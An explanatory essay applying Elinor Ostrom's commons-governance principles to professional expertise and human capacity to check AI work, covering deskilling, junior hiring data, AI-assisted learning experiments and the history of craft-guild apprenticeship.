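# Commons governance for shared human expertise and oversight capacity

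## Ostrom's account of how shared resources survive

Commons governance is the management of a shared resource, such as a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal, by the people who use it. The users decide who may take from the resource and how much, who must help maintain it, and what happens to anyone who breaks the rules. Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), a political scientist at Indiana University, collected much of the evidence that such arrangements can last and shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for that work.

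Some writers propose treating professional expertise as a commons too. Employers and the public depend on people who can check work, including the work of AI systems, yet each employer can save money by automating the junior jobs and routine work through which people learn to do this. Whether the users of such a resource could maintain it through their own rules is an open question. Any answer has to start with Ostrom's findings and the kinds of places they came from.

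### The herders' problem

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) made the best-known argument that sharing a resource ends in ruin. He asked readers to picture "a pasture open to all" on which each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. So each has a reason to add another, even after the pasture has begun to fail.

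Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, set out the argument as a game between two herders. If each limits his herd to half of what the meadow can carry, both earn 10 units of profit. If both graze as many animals as they like, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, he loses 1 unit and the other earns 11. Each herder does better by overgrazing whatever the other does (11 instead of 10, or 0 instead of −1), so two sensible people end up with nothing when both could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

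Ostrom accepted the logic but thought people applied it too widely. The prisoners in the original story cannot change their rules, and Hardin's pasture has no rules at all, but many real pastures have had associations, quotas and fines for centuries. Hardin had described open access, where nobody has the right to exclude anyone else, and he and many policy analysts mistook this for the commons in general. According to the website Power Explained, he later conceded that his account should have included the adjective "unmanaged".

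Analysts who wrongly assumed that users could not manage shared resources themselves recommended either state control or division into private plots. When governments in Nepal, Thailand, Niger and India took over village forests, they replaced local rules that had worked. In some of these countries the state then employed too few foresters to enforce the new rules, and paid them so badly that many took bribes. As a result, forests where local rules had limited use became open access.

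Ostrom used the same game to show how outside control can fail. Suppose an authority fines overgrazers 2 units. If it always knows who overgrazes, the fine works. If it judges correctly only 70 percent of the time, fining some innocent herders and missing some guilty ones, both herders still do better by overgrazing, and they now pay fines as well. The fine deters overgrazing only if accuracy exceeds 75 percent. Herders who use the same meadow year after year may well know more than a distant official. In Ostrom's model, they can also negotiate their own contract and hire somebody to enforce it, which is worthwhile as long as each herder's share of the cost stays below 10 units.

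### What kind of good is it?

Economists sort goods by excludability, which is how easily people can be kept from using a good, and subtractability, which is whether one person's use leaves less for others. A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and each person's use leaves less for others, as when one boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. A public good, such as a weather forecast, is also hard to keep people from using, but one person's use does not reduce it. Both kinds invite free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit and leaving the cost to others, but only a common-pool resource can be overused.

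Ostrom also separated the stock from the flow. The stock is the resource system, such as a fishing ground or canal, and the flow is what people draw from it, such as tonnes of fish or cubic metres of water. A renewable stock lasts as long as people withdraw, on average, no more than the system replaces.

People who share a resource face two tasks, appropriation and provision. Appropriation is taking from the resource, and the difficulty is dividing a limited flow without conflict or waste. Provision is contributing to the resource's upkeep. It resembles supplying a public good, because a clean irrigation canal serves every farmer along it, including those who didn't help clean it. The two tasks affect each other. Farmers who think the water is unfairly shared may refuse to clean the canal, and if nobody cleans it, there is soon no water to share.

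### The eight design principles

Ostrom compared mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of the institutions managing them was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. Their specific rules differed a great deal, so no single rule could explain why they had lasted. She looked for features they shared and arrived at eight design principles. She called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary.

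1. The community defines who may use the resource and where the resource ends. In 1483 the Swiss village of Törbel adopted articles under which an outsider who bought land there gained no right to the common alpine meadow.
2. The rules for taking suit local conditions and match what each user has to contribute. Under a Törbel regulation of 1517, no citizen may send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter, and households usually owe maintenance work in proportion to the cows they send.
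3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals in Valencia met at a monastery to draw up their regulations, and farmers in the district have gone on electing the officials who run the canals.
4. Monitors watch both the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves. Several Japanese villages sent young men to patrol the common forest on horseback, and in some every eligible man took a turn.
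5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the breach. A Japanese patrolman might settle an occasional offence for some cash and sake, whereas the worst offenders faced ostracism or even banishment.
6. Users can get a quick and cheap hearing for their disputes. Valencia's water court meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral and decides each case on the spot, without lawyers.
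7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules. In Alanya, Turkey, about 100 fishers share out fishing spots by lottery every September, and the mayor and the local police accept the signed list.
8. Where the resource forms part of a larger system, smaller organizations sit inside larger ones. Nine irrigation societies on one river in the Philippines each manage their own affairs, and their leaders together decide when to rebuild the dam on which all nine depend.

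### Why users keep to the rules

People who agree to a rule may later be tempted to break it. In a dry season, a Spanish farmer might save his whole crop by taking water out of turn, and the likely fine was small. Ostrom explains that most users make a conditional promise to follow the rules, except in emergencies, as long as most of the others do. They don't want to be the only one who holds back while the neighbours help themselves. The political scientist Margaret Levi had described taxpayers in similar terms, calling their behaviour quasi-voluntary compliance. They choose to pay because they expect others to pay, and they expect this partly because the state pursues those who do not.

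People who cooperate only if others do need to monitor what the others are doing. Earlier theorists had doubted that users would monitor one another, since the person monitoring does the work while everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom gave two reasons why users do it anyway. First, well-designed rules make monitoring easy. Where farmers irrigate in rotation, the next farmer waits by the canal for his turn and can see whether the one before him runs over time. Second, monitoring helps a user estimate how many people comply, which he needs to know to decide whether to keep complying himself.

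When the users pay the guards and can dismiss them, guards who slacken risk losing their jobs. In these communities, the users also kept watching the guards and each other, so if one check failed, another was in place.

Small first penalties fit the same logic. A farmer who usually obeys the rules but steals water in a desperate week is no great threat to the system. A light fine stops the breach, somewhat damages his reputation, and shows him that others who try it will probably be caught too. A severe fine could make a reliable member resentful. Penalties rise for people who cheat repeatedly because they give everyone else a reason to stop cooperating.

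Surviving books of fines from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation district organized much like Valencia, show that guards and farmers brought 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimated that the district's 1,000 or so irrigators had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, against some 200 recorded thefts, a rate of under 1 percent. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times the recorded rate would be low. Most fines were a few pennies, and two thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the book only once.

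Compliance does not have to be perfect either. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody broke the forest rules and knew their neighbours did too. Inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy. The villagers took only what they desperately needed and expected the trouble to pass, and the forest survived.

Similar arrangements can also get people to contribute work. Members of the nine Philippine societies owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid and sometimes dangerous labour in 1980 and turned up for about 94 percent of it.

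### How strong is the evidence?

Laboratory experiments can help show how the same people would behave under different rules, which historical cases cannot. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, had groups of eight students divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, whose returns fell for everybody once the group put in too much. Groups that could not talk earned about a fifth of the maximum the shared investment could yield. One discussion raised this to a little over half, even though promises were not binding, and repeated discussion raised it to nearly three quarters.

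In other sessions, participants could pay a fee to fine one another. When they could not talk, they fined each other so much that the cost used up most of what they had gained. Groups that talked first and then chose to adopt fines kept about 90 percent of the maximum after paying for the punishments. Groups that talked and rejected fines did much worse. But the groups chose for themselves, so the more cooperative ones may have been more willing to adopt fines. The experiments do show that talking alone has a large effect, and that the power to punish can do harm when people have made no agreement.

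The broadest early test of Ostrom's principles against field evidence is *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010). They scored 91 studies published after Ostrom's book from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, compared with 3.85 for detailed case studies, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

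They also coded 77 individual cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles into two parts each. Few case reports covered every principle, so the total number of cases varies by principle.

| Principle | Successful cases where present | Successful cases where absent |
|---|---|---|
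| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
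| Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government recognizes users' rights | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested organizations | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common with each principle than without it. Ten communities with monitors failed, but only one community failed where the monitors answered to the users. The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker, and the result for nested organizations narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold of statistical significance.

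These are correlations, and in some cases the condition of the resource may have shaped the rules rather than the reverse. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forest communities in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in trouble. The reviewers also relied on each author's account of both the rules and the outcome, and an author who admired a community may have described both too favorably.

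Some criticism concerns particular principles. Researchers who work with herders in the African Sahel argue that strict boundaries would harm the herders, because groups there negotiate access as needed. Others report that cooperation weakens when a community becomes connected to outside markets and its members depend less on the shared resource.

The limits of Ostrom's own sample matter more here. She chose the cases behind the principles because they had endured, and said they were not a random sample. She compared them with failures later in the book, which helps, but nobody can work out from such a collection how often self-government succeeds. All the resources she studied were renewable, and each lay within one country and served between 50 and 15,000 people who earned much of their living from it. Populations in the long-lasting cases were stable, and people expected their grandchildren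 to farm the same land. She also left out cases where users could do major harm to outsiders.

An occupation such as nursing differs in nearly all of these respects. It has far more members, they can move or leave, and patients bear much of the harm if skill declines. Cox and colleagues thought that several principles might plausibly work on a larger scale, but they had no data to test this.

### Skilled people as the shared resource

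In the case of human skill, the stock corresponds to the expert pool, meaning all the people in an occupation who can do and judge its work without AI assistance. Oversight capacity, the amount of competent human checking available for a given kind of work, is closer to a flow. It depends on time as well as skill. Even an excellent radiologist cannot check much with ten seconds for each scan.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that used to exercise it. Unlike a fish stock, which shrinks when people take too much, a skill can fade because nobody uses it.

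The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about the control of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave human operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators keep their manual skill by using it, and automation gives them far fewer chances to do so. When the machine fails, the situation is probably unusual, so operators need more skill than they needed in normal operation, even though they have had much less practice.

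Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand. The plant depends on that experience, and their successors will not have had the same training. An employer may therefore notice no loss for some years after automating.

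## The proposal to treat professional expertise as a commons

Bainbridge wrote about single industrial plants. In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026), Nolan Lovett, a researcher at the NATO Special Operations University in Belgium, applies similar reasoning to whole professions. He argues that employers who replace junior staff with AI could together deplete a pool of experts that they all need. He calls this pool the cognitive commons and gives three premises to justify the name.

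### Lovett's three premises

Employers depend on a shared pool of experts. Few train everyone they need, so they hire experienced people from one another. They also benefit from experts they never employ, such as the outside specialists they consult in a crisis and the regulators who check their industry.

Nobody can keep an employer out of the pool of trained professionals, because a firm that has abolished its junior posts can still hire someone who spent ten years learning the job at a competitor.

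Employers can degrade the pool of expertise by ending the junior work that renews it. In many professions, beginners learn by doing the simpler parts of the job under supervision before moving on to harder ones. A firm that automates the simpler parts keeps all the savings on salaries and training, while every employer in the field shares the loss of a future expert. Lovett compares this to the overgrazing in Hardin's pasture.

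The damage would take years to show, because the experts employers can hire today began their careers 5 to 20 years ago. Lovett expects that if firms started cutting junior posts in 2023, the effect on the supply of experienced workers will appear between 2030 and 2045. Until then, an employer who advertises for an expert will still get good applicants.

The pool of expertise has lasted even though firms could always hire people whom others had trained. Lovett attributes this to what he calls accidental alignment. Firms took on beginners to do routine work, and the beginners became experts along the way. Trainees at a law firm, for example, learned some law by reading through boxes of documents. Once AI can read the documents, the firm no longer needs the trainees, though the profession still needs new lawyers. Unlike Ostrom's irrigators, who had rules for maintaining their canals, many professions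 have never had rules requiring employers to train beginners.

Junior jobs can also remain while the people in them stop learning. A beginner who gets finished answers from an AI system may produce good work without the effort that builds skill, and employment statistics would not show this.

Several studies, including one of colonoscopy, have found that people who perform well with AI do worse or no better without it. But Lovett calls the depletion of a whole profession "a structural prediction" and "not an observed outcome", and says most professions show no measurable disruption to hiring. His argument also assumes that AI will continue to need human checkers.

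### The validation tether

Lovett uses the term "validation tether" to mean that supervising AI well depends on skills people acquired without it. He distinguishes two kinds of checking. Surface validation means looking for obvious faults, such as nonsense, contradictions or bad formatting, and people can learn it just by using AI systems. Substantive validation means finding errors in work that looks right. For example, a program may run correctly but be so badly designed that it will be hard to maintain, and only someone who understands software architecture will notice.

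If he is right, employers who automate junior work are cutting off the supply of people who could tell them whether the automation works.

The experiments Lovett cites only partly support this. In one, by Vicente and Matute (2023), participants received biased recommendations from an AI system and kept repeating the bias after they lost access to the system. Of these participants, 80.7 percent had noticed errors in the recommendations. Lovett concludes that they lacked the knowledge to overrule the system. But they may have simply deferred to it, and more training in the subject might not change that. He partly accepts this, and adds that a checker needs the habit of questioning answers as well as knowledge.

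In another experiment, elite management consultants did worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities, so expertise does not guarantee good checking. Lovett's claim that good checking requires expertise is plausible, but it is supported mostly by argument.

### Which occupations are most vulnerable

Lovett lists five factors that affect how vulnerable an occupation is:

- **Task substitutability:** the risk is higher if AI can do the tasks on which beginners learn.
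- **Regulatory intensity:** the risk is lower if regulators demand documented human expertise and supervised practice.
- **Safety criticality:** the risk is lower if failures of expertise have immediate and visible consequences.
- **Strength of the professional association:** the risk is lower if an association can enforce training standards.
- **Work modularization:** the risk is higher if employers can split the work into separate tasks and hand some of them to AI.

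He puts software engineering, financial analysis and legal research among the more vulnerable fields. He expects medicine and engineering to decline more slowly because they are regulated and mistakes in them are dangerous. Nursing and the building trades face less risk because beginners learn them largely through physical work.

Lovett does not weight the factors, so they are of little help when they conflict. Law has strong professional associations, for instance, yet he considers legal research highly vulnerable. He offers the list as a source of predictions for others to test.

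### Does expertise fit the definition?

Lovett describes expertise as "non-rivalrous in access but collectively degradable". Non-rivalrous access means that one person's use does not reduce another's, which would make expertise closer to a public good than to a common-pool resource. The right label depends on which benefit of expertise is being considered.

| Benefit | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep others out? | Closest type of good |
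|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of an expert's work | Yes | Yes, by contract | Private good |
| The pool of experts open to recruitment | Yes | Hardly | Common-pool resource |
| A generally competent profession | No | No | Public good |

An employer that hires an expert takes that person away from rivals. It can also stop rivals from using the hours it has paid for, so an hour of expert work is much like anything else people buy. But it cannot easily stop rivals from making its experts a better offer. General reliance on a competent profession is different. If most structural engineers are competent, everyone who crosses a bridge benefits, and one person's crossing does not reduce the benefit to others.

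A depleted fishery may recover if fishing stops, but Lovett himself notes that leaving expertise unused does not renew it. Difficult work takes up an expert's time but helps preserve the skill, so heavy use of experts is not the main danger.

For this reason his comparison with overgrazing is somewhat misleading. A firm that closes its trainee scheme stops contributing to the pool of experts, like a farmer who no longer helps to clean the canal, but at first it takes no more experts from the pool than before. In Ostrom's terms this is mainly a problem of provision, and a quota on hiring experts would do little to solve it. Useful rules would have to set how much training and practice each employer must provide. The Philippine irrigation societies, whose members owed a set amount of labour, are a closer model than a fishery with catch limits.

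The users are also harder to identify. In Törbel, the villagers who made the grazing rules owned the cows and lost out if the pasture failed. In a profession, employers decide whether to keep junior posts, practitioners have the skills, and clients or patients suffer many of the consequences of bad work. Their interests differ, and senior practitioners might even earn more if they had fewer successors. A professional association can discipline a member who loses competence, but it may have no power over a company that stops hiring beginners. Giving the people affected a say in the rules, as in Ostrom's cases, would mean including employers, practitioners and perhaps the public.

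### The poaching problem

Economists studied the training side of this long before AI. In *Human Capital* (1964), Gary Becker separated training useful only to the current employer from general training, which a worker can also use at other firms. General training exposes a firm to the poaching problem, where it loses a worker it trained to a competitor that did not pay for the training.

An invented example shows how automation could make this worse. Suppose a fully trained expert will bring employers a surplus of $120,000, which is the value of the expert's work minus the cost of employment. The firm that trains the expert has a 25 percent chance of keeping them, so it can expect $30,000 of the surplus, and the rest goes to competitors.

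Training juniors costs a firm money, but at first their work offsets most of it, leaving a net cost of $10,000. Then AI takes over that work, and the net cost rises to $40,000.

| | Juniors do the routine work | AI does the routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of training | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Surplus the training firm expects | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Training firm's expected result | $20,000 gain | $10,000 loss |
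| Result for all employers together | $110,000 gain | $80,000 gain |

The firm stops training juniors, although training them would still leave employers as a group $80,000 better off. Workers are no more likely to leave than before. The juniors' output had made training worthwhile for the firm despite poaching, an example of accidental alignment.

The result depends on the figures. The firm would break even again if it could keep one trainee in three, or if AI raised the surplus to $160,000 by making experts more productive. If AI made experts unnecessary, the surplus would disappear and employers would lose nothing by ending the training.

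Becker's reply to the poaching problem was that general training raises what workers can earn anywhere, so they have a reason to pay for it by accepting low wages while they learn. In the example, the firm would break even again if the trainee gave up $10,000 in pay, and the trainee would gain if expertise later raised their earnings by more than that. In a fully competitive labour market, experts would earn the full value of their work, so employers would have no surplus to lose to poachers, and trainees would bear the cost of training and receive the return.

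### Ide's model of mentors and novices

Beginners can pay for training by accepting low wages, but only up to a point, because wages cannot fall below zero. Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, builds a mathematical model around this limit in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026). The paper concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts cannot fully put into words and that beginners learn by working beside them.

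Beginners cannot easily borrow to pay for such learning, because nobody can verify exactly what an expert has passed on and a lender cannot repossess it if they default. Beginners without savings can therefore offer only their work in exchange, and automation makes that work less valuable.

In the model everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. The steps are as follows:

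1. Each expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of them, and novices do the remaining N − I.
2. An expert who runs a project therefore takes on N − I novices. Ide assumes that this number is greater than one.
3. Each novice ends up exactly as skilled as his or her mentor.
4. The least skilled experts cannot profitably hire anyone, so their skills die out, while each of the better experts leaves more than one successor. Average skill rises from one generation to the next.
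5. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per generation. The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when outstanding experts are less rare.

Novices accept lower pay to work with better experts. The very best experts pay novices nothing and still have more applicants than places. Ide also counts long hours as a form of lower pay, as when a junior investment banker works 100 hours a week for access to good mentors.

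With the values Ide uses for illustration (N = 2.7, I = 1, θ = 0.5), each active expert has 1.7 novices on average, and output grows by about 30 percent per generation. If machines take over another 0.5 units of routine tasks, each expert has 1.2 novices and growth falls to about 10 percent. Output at first jumps by about 68 percent, partly because the machines in this example are twice as productive as novices. After three generations, slower growth has erased this gain, and output is then lower than it would have been without the new machines. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real economy.

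Every novice in this example still has a job, so a count of junior jobs would not show the decline in mentoring. Some novices who would have worked with the best experts now work with weaker ones, learn less from them, and become weaker mentors themselves.

The change can also leave society worse off overall if people give enough weight to future income. The most sought-after experts decide how much to automate, and they ignore part of the loss because novices cannot pay them to keep the places open.

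Under other conditions Ide finds that technology speeds growth up:

- New technology may create tasks that need people, so that each expert takes on more novices.
- Automation may save so much supervision that experts can run more projects at once. Each project then has fewer novices, but the best experts may train more of them in total. This requires machines much more productive than novices, and it fails if the slowest human tasks still tie up the expert's time.

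Automating chores from which novices learn nothing does no harm to learning either.

Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but points out that nobody has systematically tracked where the affected juniors go.

The model only partly supports Lovett. It shows how firms acting sensibly could automate too much, but as long as each expert has more than one novice, skill keeps rising, though more slowly, which is far from running out of experts. The zero limit also applies only to the most desirable mentors, and ordinary junior jobs pay well above zero. But trainees have rent to pay and many countries have minimum wages, so the practical limit is higher than zero and may affect many more jobs.

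### What has happened to junior jobs

Both Lovett and Ide rely on *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records from the company ADP to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. The paper reported in November 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

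In an August 2026 revision with data up to June, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a simpler measure, which compares the employment of young workers in exposed occupations with what it would be if it had kept pace with that of other young workers. The shortfall was 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds dropped by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to support their own work.

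This is roughly the pattern one would expect from Lovett's argument. But he goes too far when he says that the 16 percent decline represents positions that "simply no longer exist". The figure compares groups of occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that it does not establish AI as the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They also find no sign of economy-wide job losses.

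They find that the exposed occupations have so far adjusted through employment rather than base pay. If trainees were buying their training with lower wages, as Becker's reply suggests, one would expect starting pay to fall. Pay may take longer to adjust, but there is little sign yet that beginners are accepting less to make up for the lost value of their work.

Evidence from Denmark casts more doubt on AI as the cause. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountancy, law and software development, and linked their answers to official records of jobs and pay. It also found a decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Chatbot use had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the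 results ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent.

This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of occupations, because it separates employers who adopted AI from those who did not. But the records end in December 2024, when AI systems could do much less than they can now. Employers who have not adopted AI may also hire less because they expect to adopt it later, or because competitors who use it have taken some of their business. The comparison would miss these effects.

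The Danish survey also suggests that AI creates some demand for checking. About 17 percent of chatbot users whose employers promoted the technology reported entirely new tasks, including reviewing AI output, compared with about 8 percent of other chatbot users. If that continues, employers will need more oversight capacity while some of them are hiring fewer of the people who could later provide it.

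The evidence from France is similarly mixed. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. It also reported that fewer contracts were ending and that firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. If people stay longer in their jobs, firms have fewer vacancies to fill, so a fall in hiring can overstate the loss of places for beginners.

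Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

Together, these studies make it likely that young people have found it harder to enter AI-exposed occupations in several countries. How much of this is due to AI is unsettled. None of the studies measured skill, so they can't show whether any profession is losing expertise. The effect of a lasting fall in junior hiring would also depend on how fast and how much the remaining beginners learned.

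### What beginners learn when AI helps

Experiments can test this directly, though only over short periods. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The library, Trio, provides ready-made code for writing programs that handle several operations at once. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior, and all had used the programming language Python at least once a week for over a year.

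Participants were randomly assigned to work either with the AI assistant or with documentation and web searches. Everyone completed two programming tasks and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group scored about 50 percent and the others about 65 percent, The Decoder reported. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

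Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway, so the experiment cannot show that their questions caused the higher scores.

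The study was also small and covered a single short session. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models. A better assistant might explain things more clearly, or it might do the whole task and leave the beginner even less to work out.

Other experiments have had different results, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised later scores on a test without AI by a modest 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained had mainly used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their advantage when they worked alone. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.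 Most of the decline was among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

An employer could therefore keep all its junior posts and still produce few experts if the juniors hand their work to AI. A rule that only counted trainees would not detect this, so someone would also have to check what the trainees could do without AI.

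## Apprenticeship under craft guilds and German chambers

From about 1100, craftsmen in most European towns formed guilds, associations whose members had the exclusive right to practise a trade in a particular area. A guild decided who could learn the trade, how long training lasted and who could open a workshop. Governments abolished the last European guilds in 1883. In Germany, chambers of crafts and chambers of industry and commerce now register apprentices, supervise the firms that train them and organize their examinations.

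### How craft guilds regulated training

A boy who wanted to learn a craft began as an apprentice, working for a master for little or no pay. In continental Europe this usually lasted three or four years (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018, *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*). An English law of 1563 set the term at seven years. Apprentices tended to start with deliveries, cleaning and guarding the shop, and masters trusted them with expensive materials only later. They learned mostly by watching and copying.

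*The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014), a survey, describes the stages after apprenticeship. Many guilds required a former apprentice to spend several years as a journeyman, working for other masters by the day and often moving from town to town. Only masters could work independently, and to become one a journeyman often had to pass an examination or make a masterpiece, which the guild used to judge his skill.

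Some guilds also limited how many apprentices a master could take, or how many masters a town could have. The clockmakers of seventeenth-century Paris allowed no more than 72 masters in a city of half a million people. A limit on apprentices can protect training, since a master with ten boys has little time to teach any of them, but it also reduces the number of future competitors. Masters could easily ignore such limits, according to Epstein (1998) in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*.

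Guild officers inspected workshops infrequently. When London had almost half a million inhabitants, its coopers' guild visited no more than 30 workplaces every three months. In larger cities, officers followed fixed routes on fixed dates. Guilds never specified what a master had to teach, because officers could judge an apprentice's skill only after the training.

Fines for breaking a guild's employment rules could be much larger than fines for poor workmanship. Ogilvie found that fines for poor workmanship were usually too small to deter it, and a German inspector complained in 1660 that anyone who criticized the checking of cloth made enemies. But in 1669 a town court fined a weaver the equivalent of a maidservant's annual wage for employing a woman to weave, against his guild's rules. In 1781 a guild of pinmakers in Normandy fined a journeyman five years' wages for quitting his job.

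### Guilds as a kind of commons

Tine De Moor (2008) argued in *The Silent Revolution* that guilds and the commons that managed shared land were the same kind of institution. Both spread through the Low Countries in the late Middle Ages, and in both a limited group made and enforced its own rules. Members often swore an oath on joining, so everybody knew who belonged. Guilds often required masters to set up shop in the same area, where they could watch each other, and some commons fined members who did not report a neighbour they saw cheating. Fines rose in stages, as in Ostrom's design principles, and the worst offenders faced expulsion.

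These institutions also lasted. Of 1,033 guilds founded in the southern Netherlands before 1784, only 19 percent had disappeared by then.

De Moor described guild members' knowledge and skill as their shared resource. Members could not easily keep it to themselves, because anyone who learned a technique could pass it on. De Moor acknowledged that guilds were worried about running short of customers, not about using up the skill, since practising a skill does not deplete it. If too many people made shoes, the price would fall and shoemakers would lose their secure income.

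Guilds are a limited model for preserving expertise because keeping strangers out of a trade leaves fewer people who know it, whereas keeping them off a pasture leaves more grass. A guild's reputation is more like a shared pasture. A master who sold bad cloth as guild cloth profited from the guild's good name and damaged it for everyone else, much like a herder who grazed too many cows.

A later review, *Tine De Moor's 'Silent Revolution'* (2013), found a problem with De Moor's explanation of why these institutions emerged, but this problem does not affect the similarities between their rules.

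### Epstein's case for the guilds

Epstein thought guilds existed mainly to make training worthwhile. A master spent time and materials on an apprentice and recovered the cost later, when the apprentice had become useful but still worked for less than the market wage. At that point a rival master could poach the apprentice.

The apprentice took a risk too, since a master might use him as cheap labour and dismiss him before he had learned the craft. Guilds tried to make both sides keep the agreement. Every master in the trade had to belong, so the others could boycott one who broke the rules. If a master died, the guild found his apprentice a new one. Masters charged apprentices a fee at the start, raised their pay each year and promised them a payment at the end, so leaving early was expensive. Epstein described guilds as "cost sharing rather than price-fixing cartels".

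Payments of this kind cannot solve the problem alone, because somebody still has to enforce the contract. De la Croix and colleagues point out that if the master owes money at the end of the training, he is the one who can gain by cheating.

Guilds were not the only institutions that could regulate apprenticeship. Some Dutch towns set up separate public bodies to regulate training. In late seventeenth-century London, many apprentices left their masters before their seven years were up, often by mutual agreement. About 5 percent of apprenticeship contracts ended up in the Lord Mayor's Court, which released apprentices fairly readily. Many English masters protected themselves by charging parents in advance. In London, 74 percent of apprentice engravers paid such a fee, compared with 17 percent of apprentice blacksmiths.

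Apprenticeship did well in England even though guilds were weakening. Wallis (2025), in *Apprenticeship and economic growth in early modern England*, credits it with building the country's skills and contributing to economic growth. Epstein was probably right that masters and apprentices needed some protection from each other, but courts and advance payments could provide much of it.

### Ogilvie's case against them

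Ogilvie argues that guilds mainly served their existing masters. Many new masters had never completed the training that guilds supposedly required. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had served a proper apprenticeship. A third were masters' children who had not been apprentices, and a quarter had obtained special privileges. In the ribbon-makers' guild of Rouen, fewer than one in ten new masters had served a guild apprenticeship.

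The masters who ran a guild had good reasons to allow this, since they could pass the business on to their sons and sell admission to others. In the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch, the butchers' guild admitted members' children as toddlers.

Ogilvie also compared places with and without guilds. Linen weavers and scythe makers had guilds in many parts of Germany and Austria but not in many parts of England and the Low Countries, where people learned the same trades through private contracts or informally. Women and Jews whom guilds had refused to train often acquired the skills anyway, and customers were happy to hire them. Several unguilded industries took business from guilded competitors, which suggests that they could find skilled workers without guild training.

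The barriers to becoming a guild master were high. Ogilvie's *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness* (2020) used a database of more than 17,000 observations of guilds in 23 European societies. In a sample of 1,102 guilds, the average fee for becoming a master was 276 days of a labourer's wages. Masters' sons paid 43 percent of what other local applicants paid. Fewer than 1 percent of guilds admitted women as masters.

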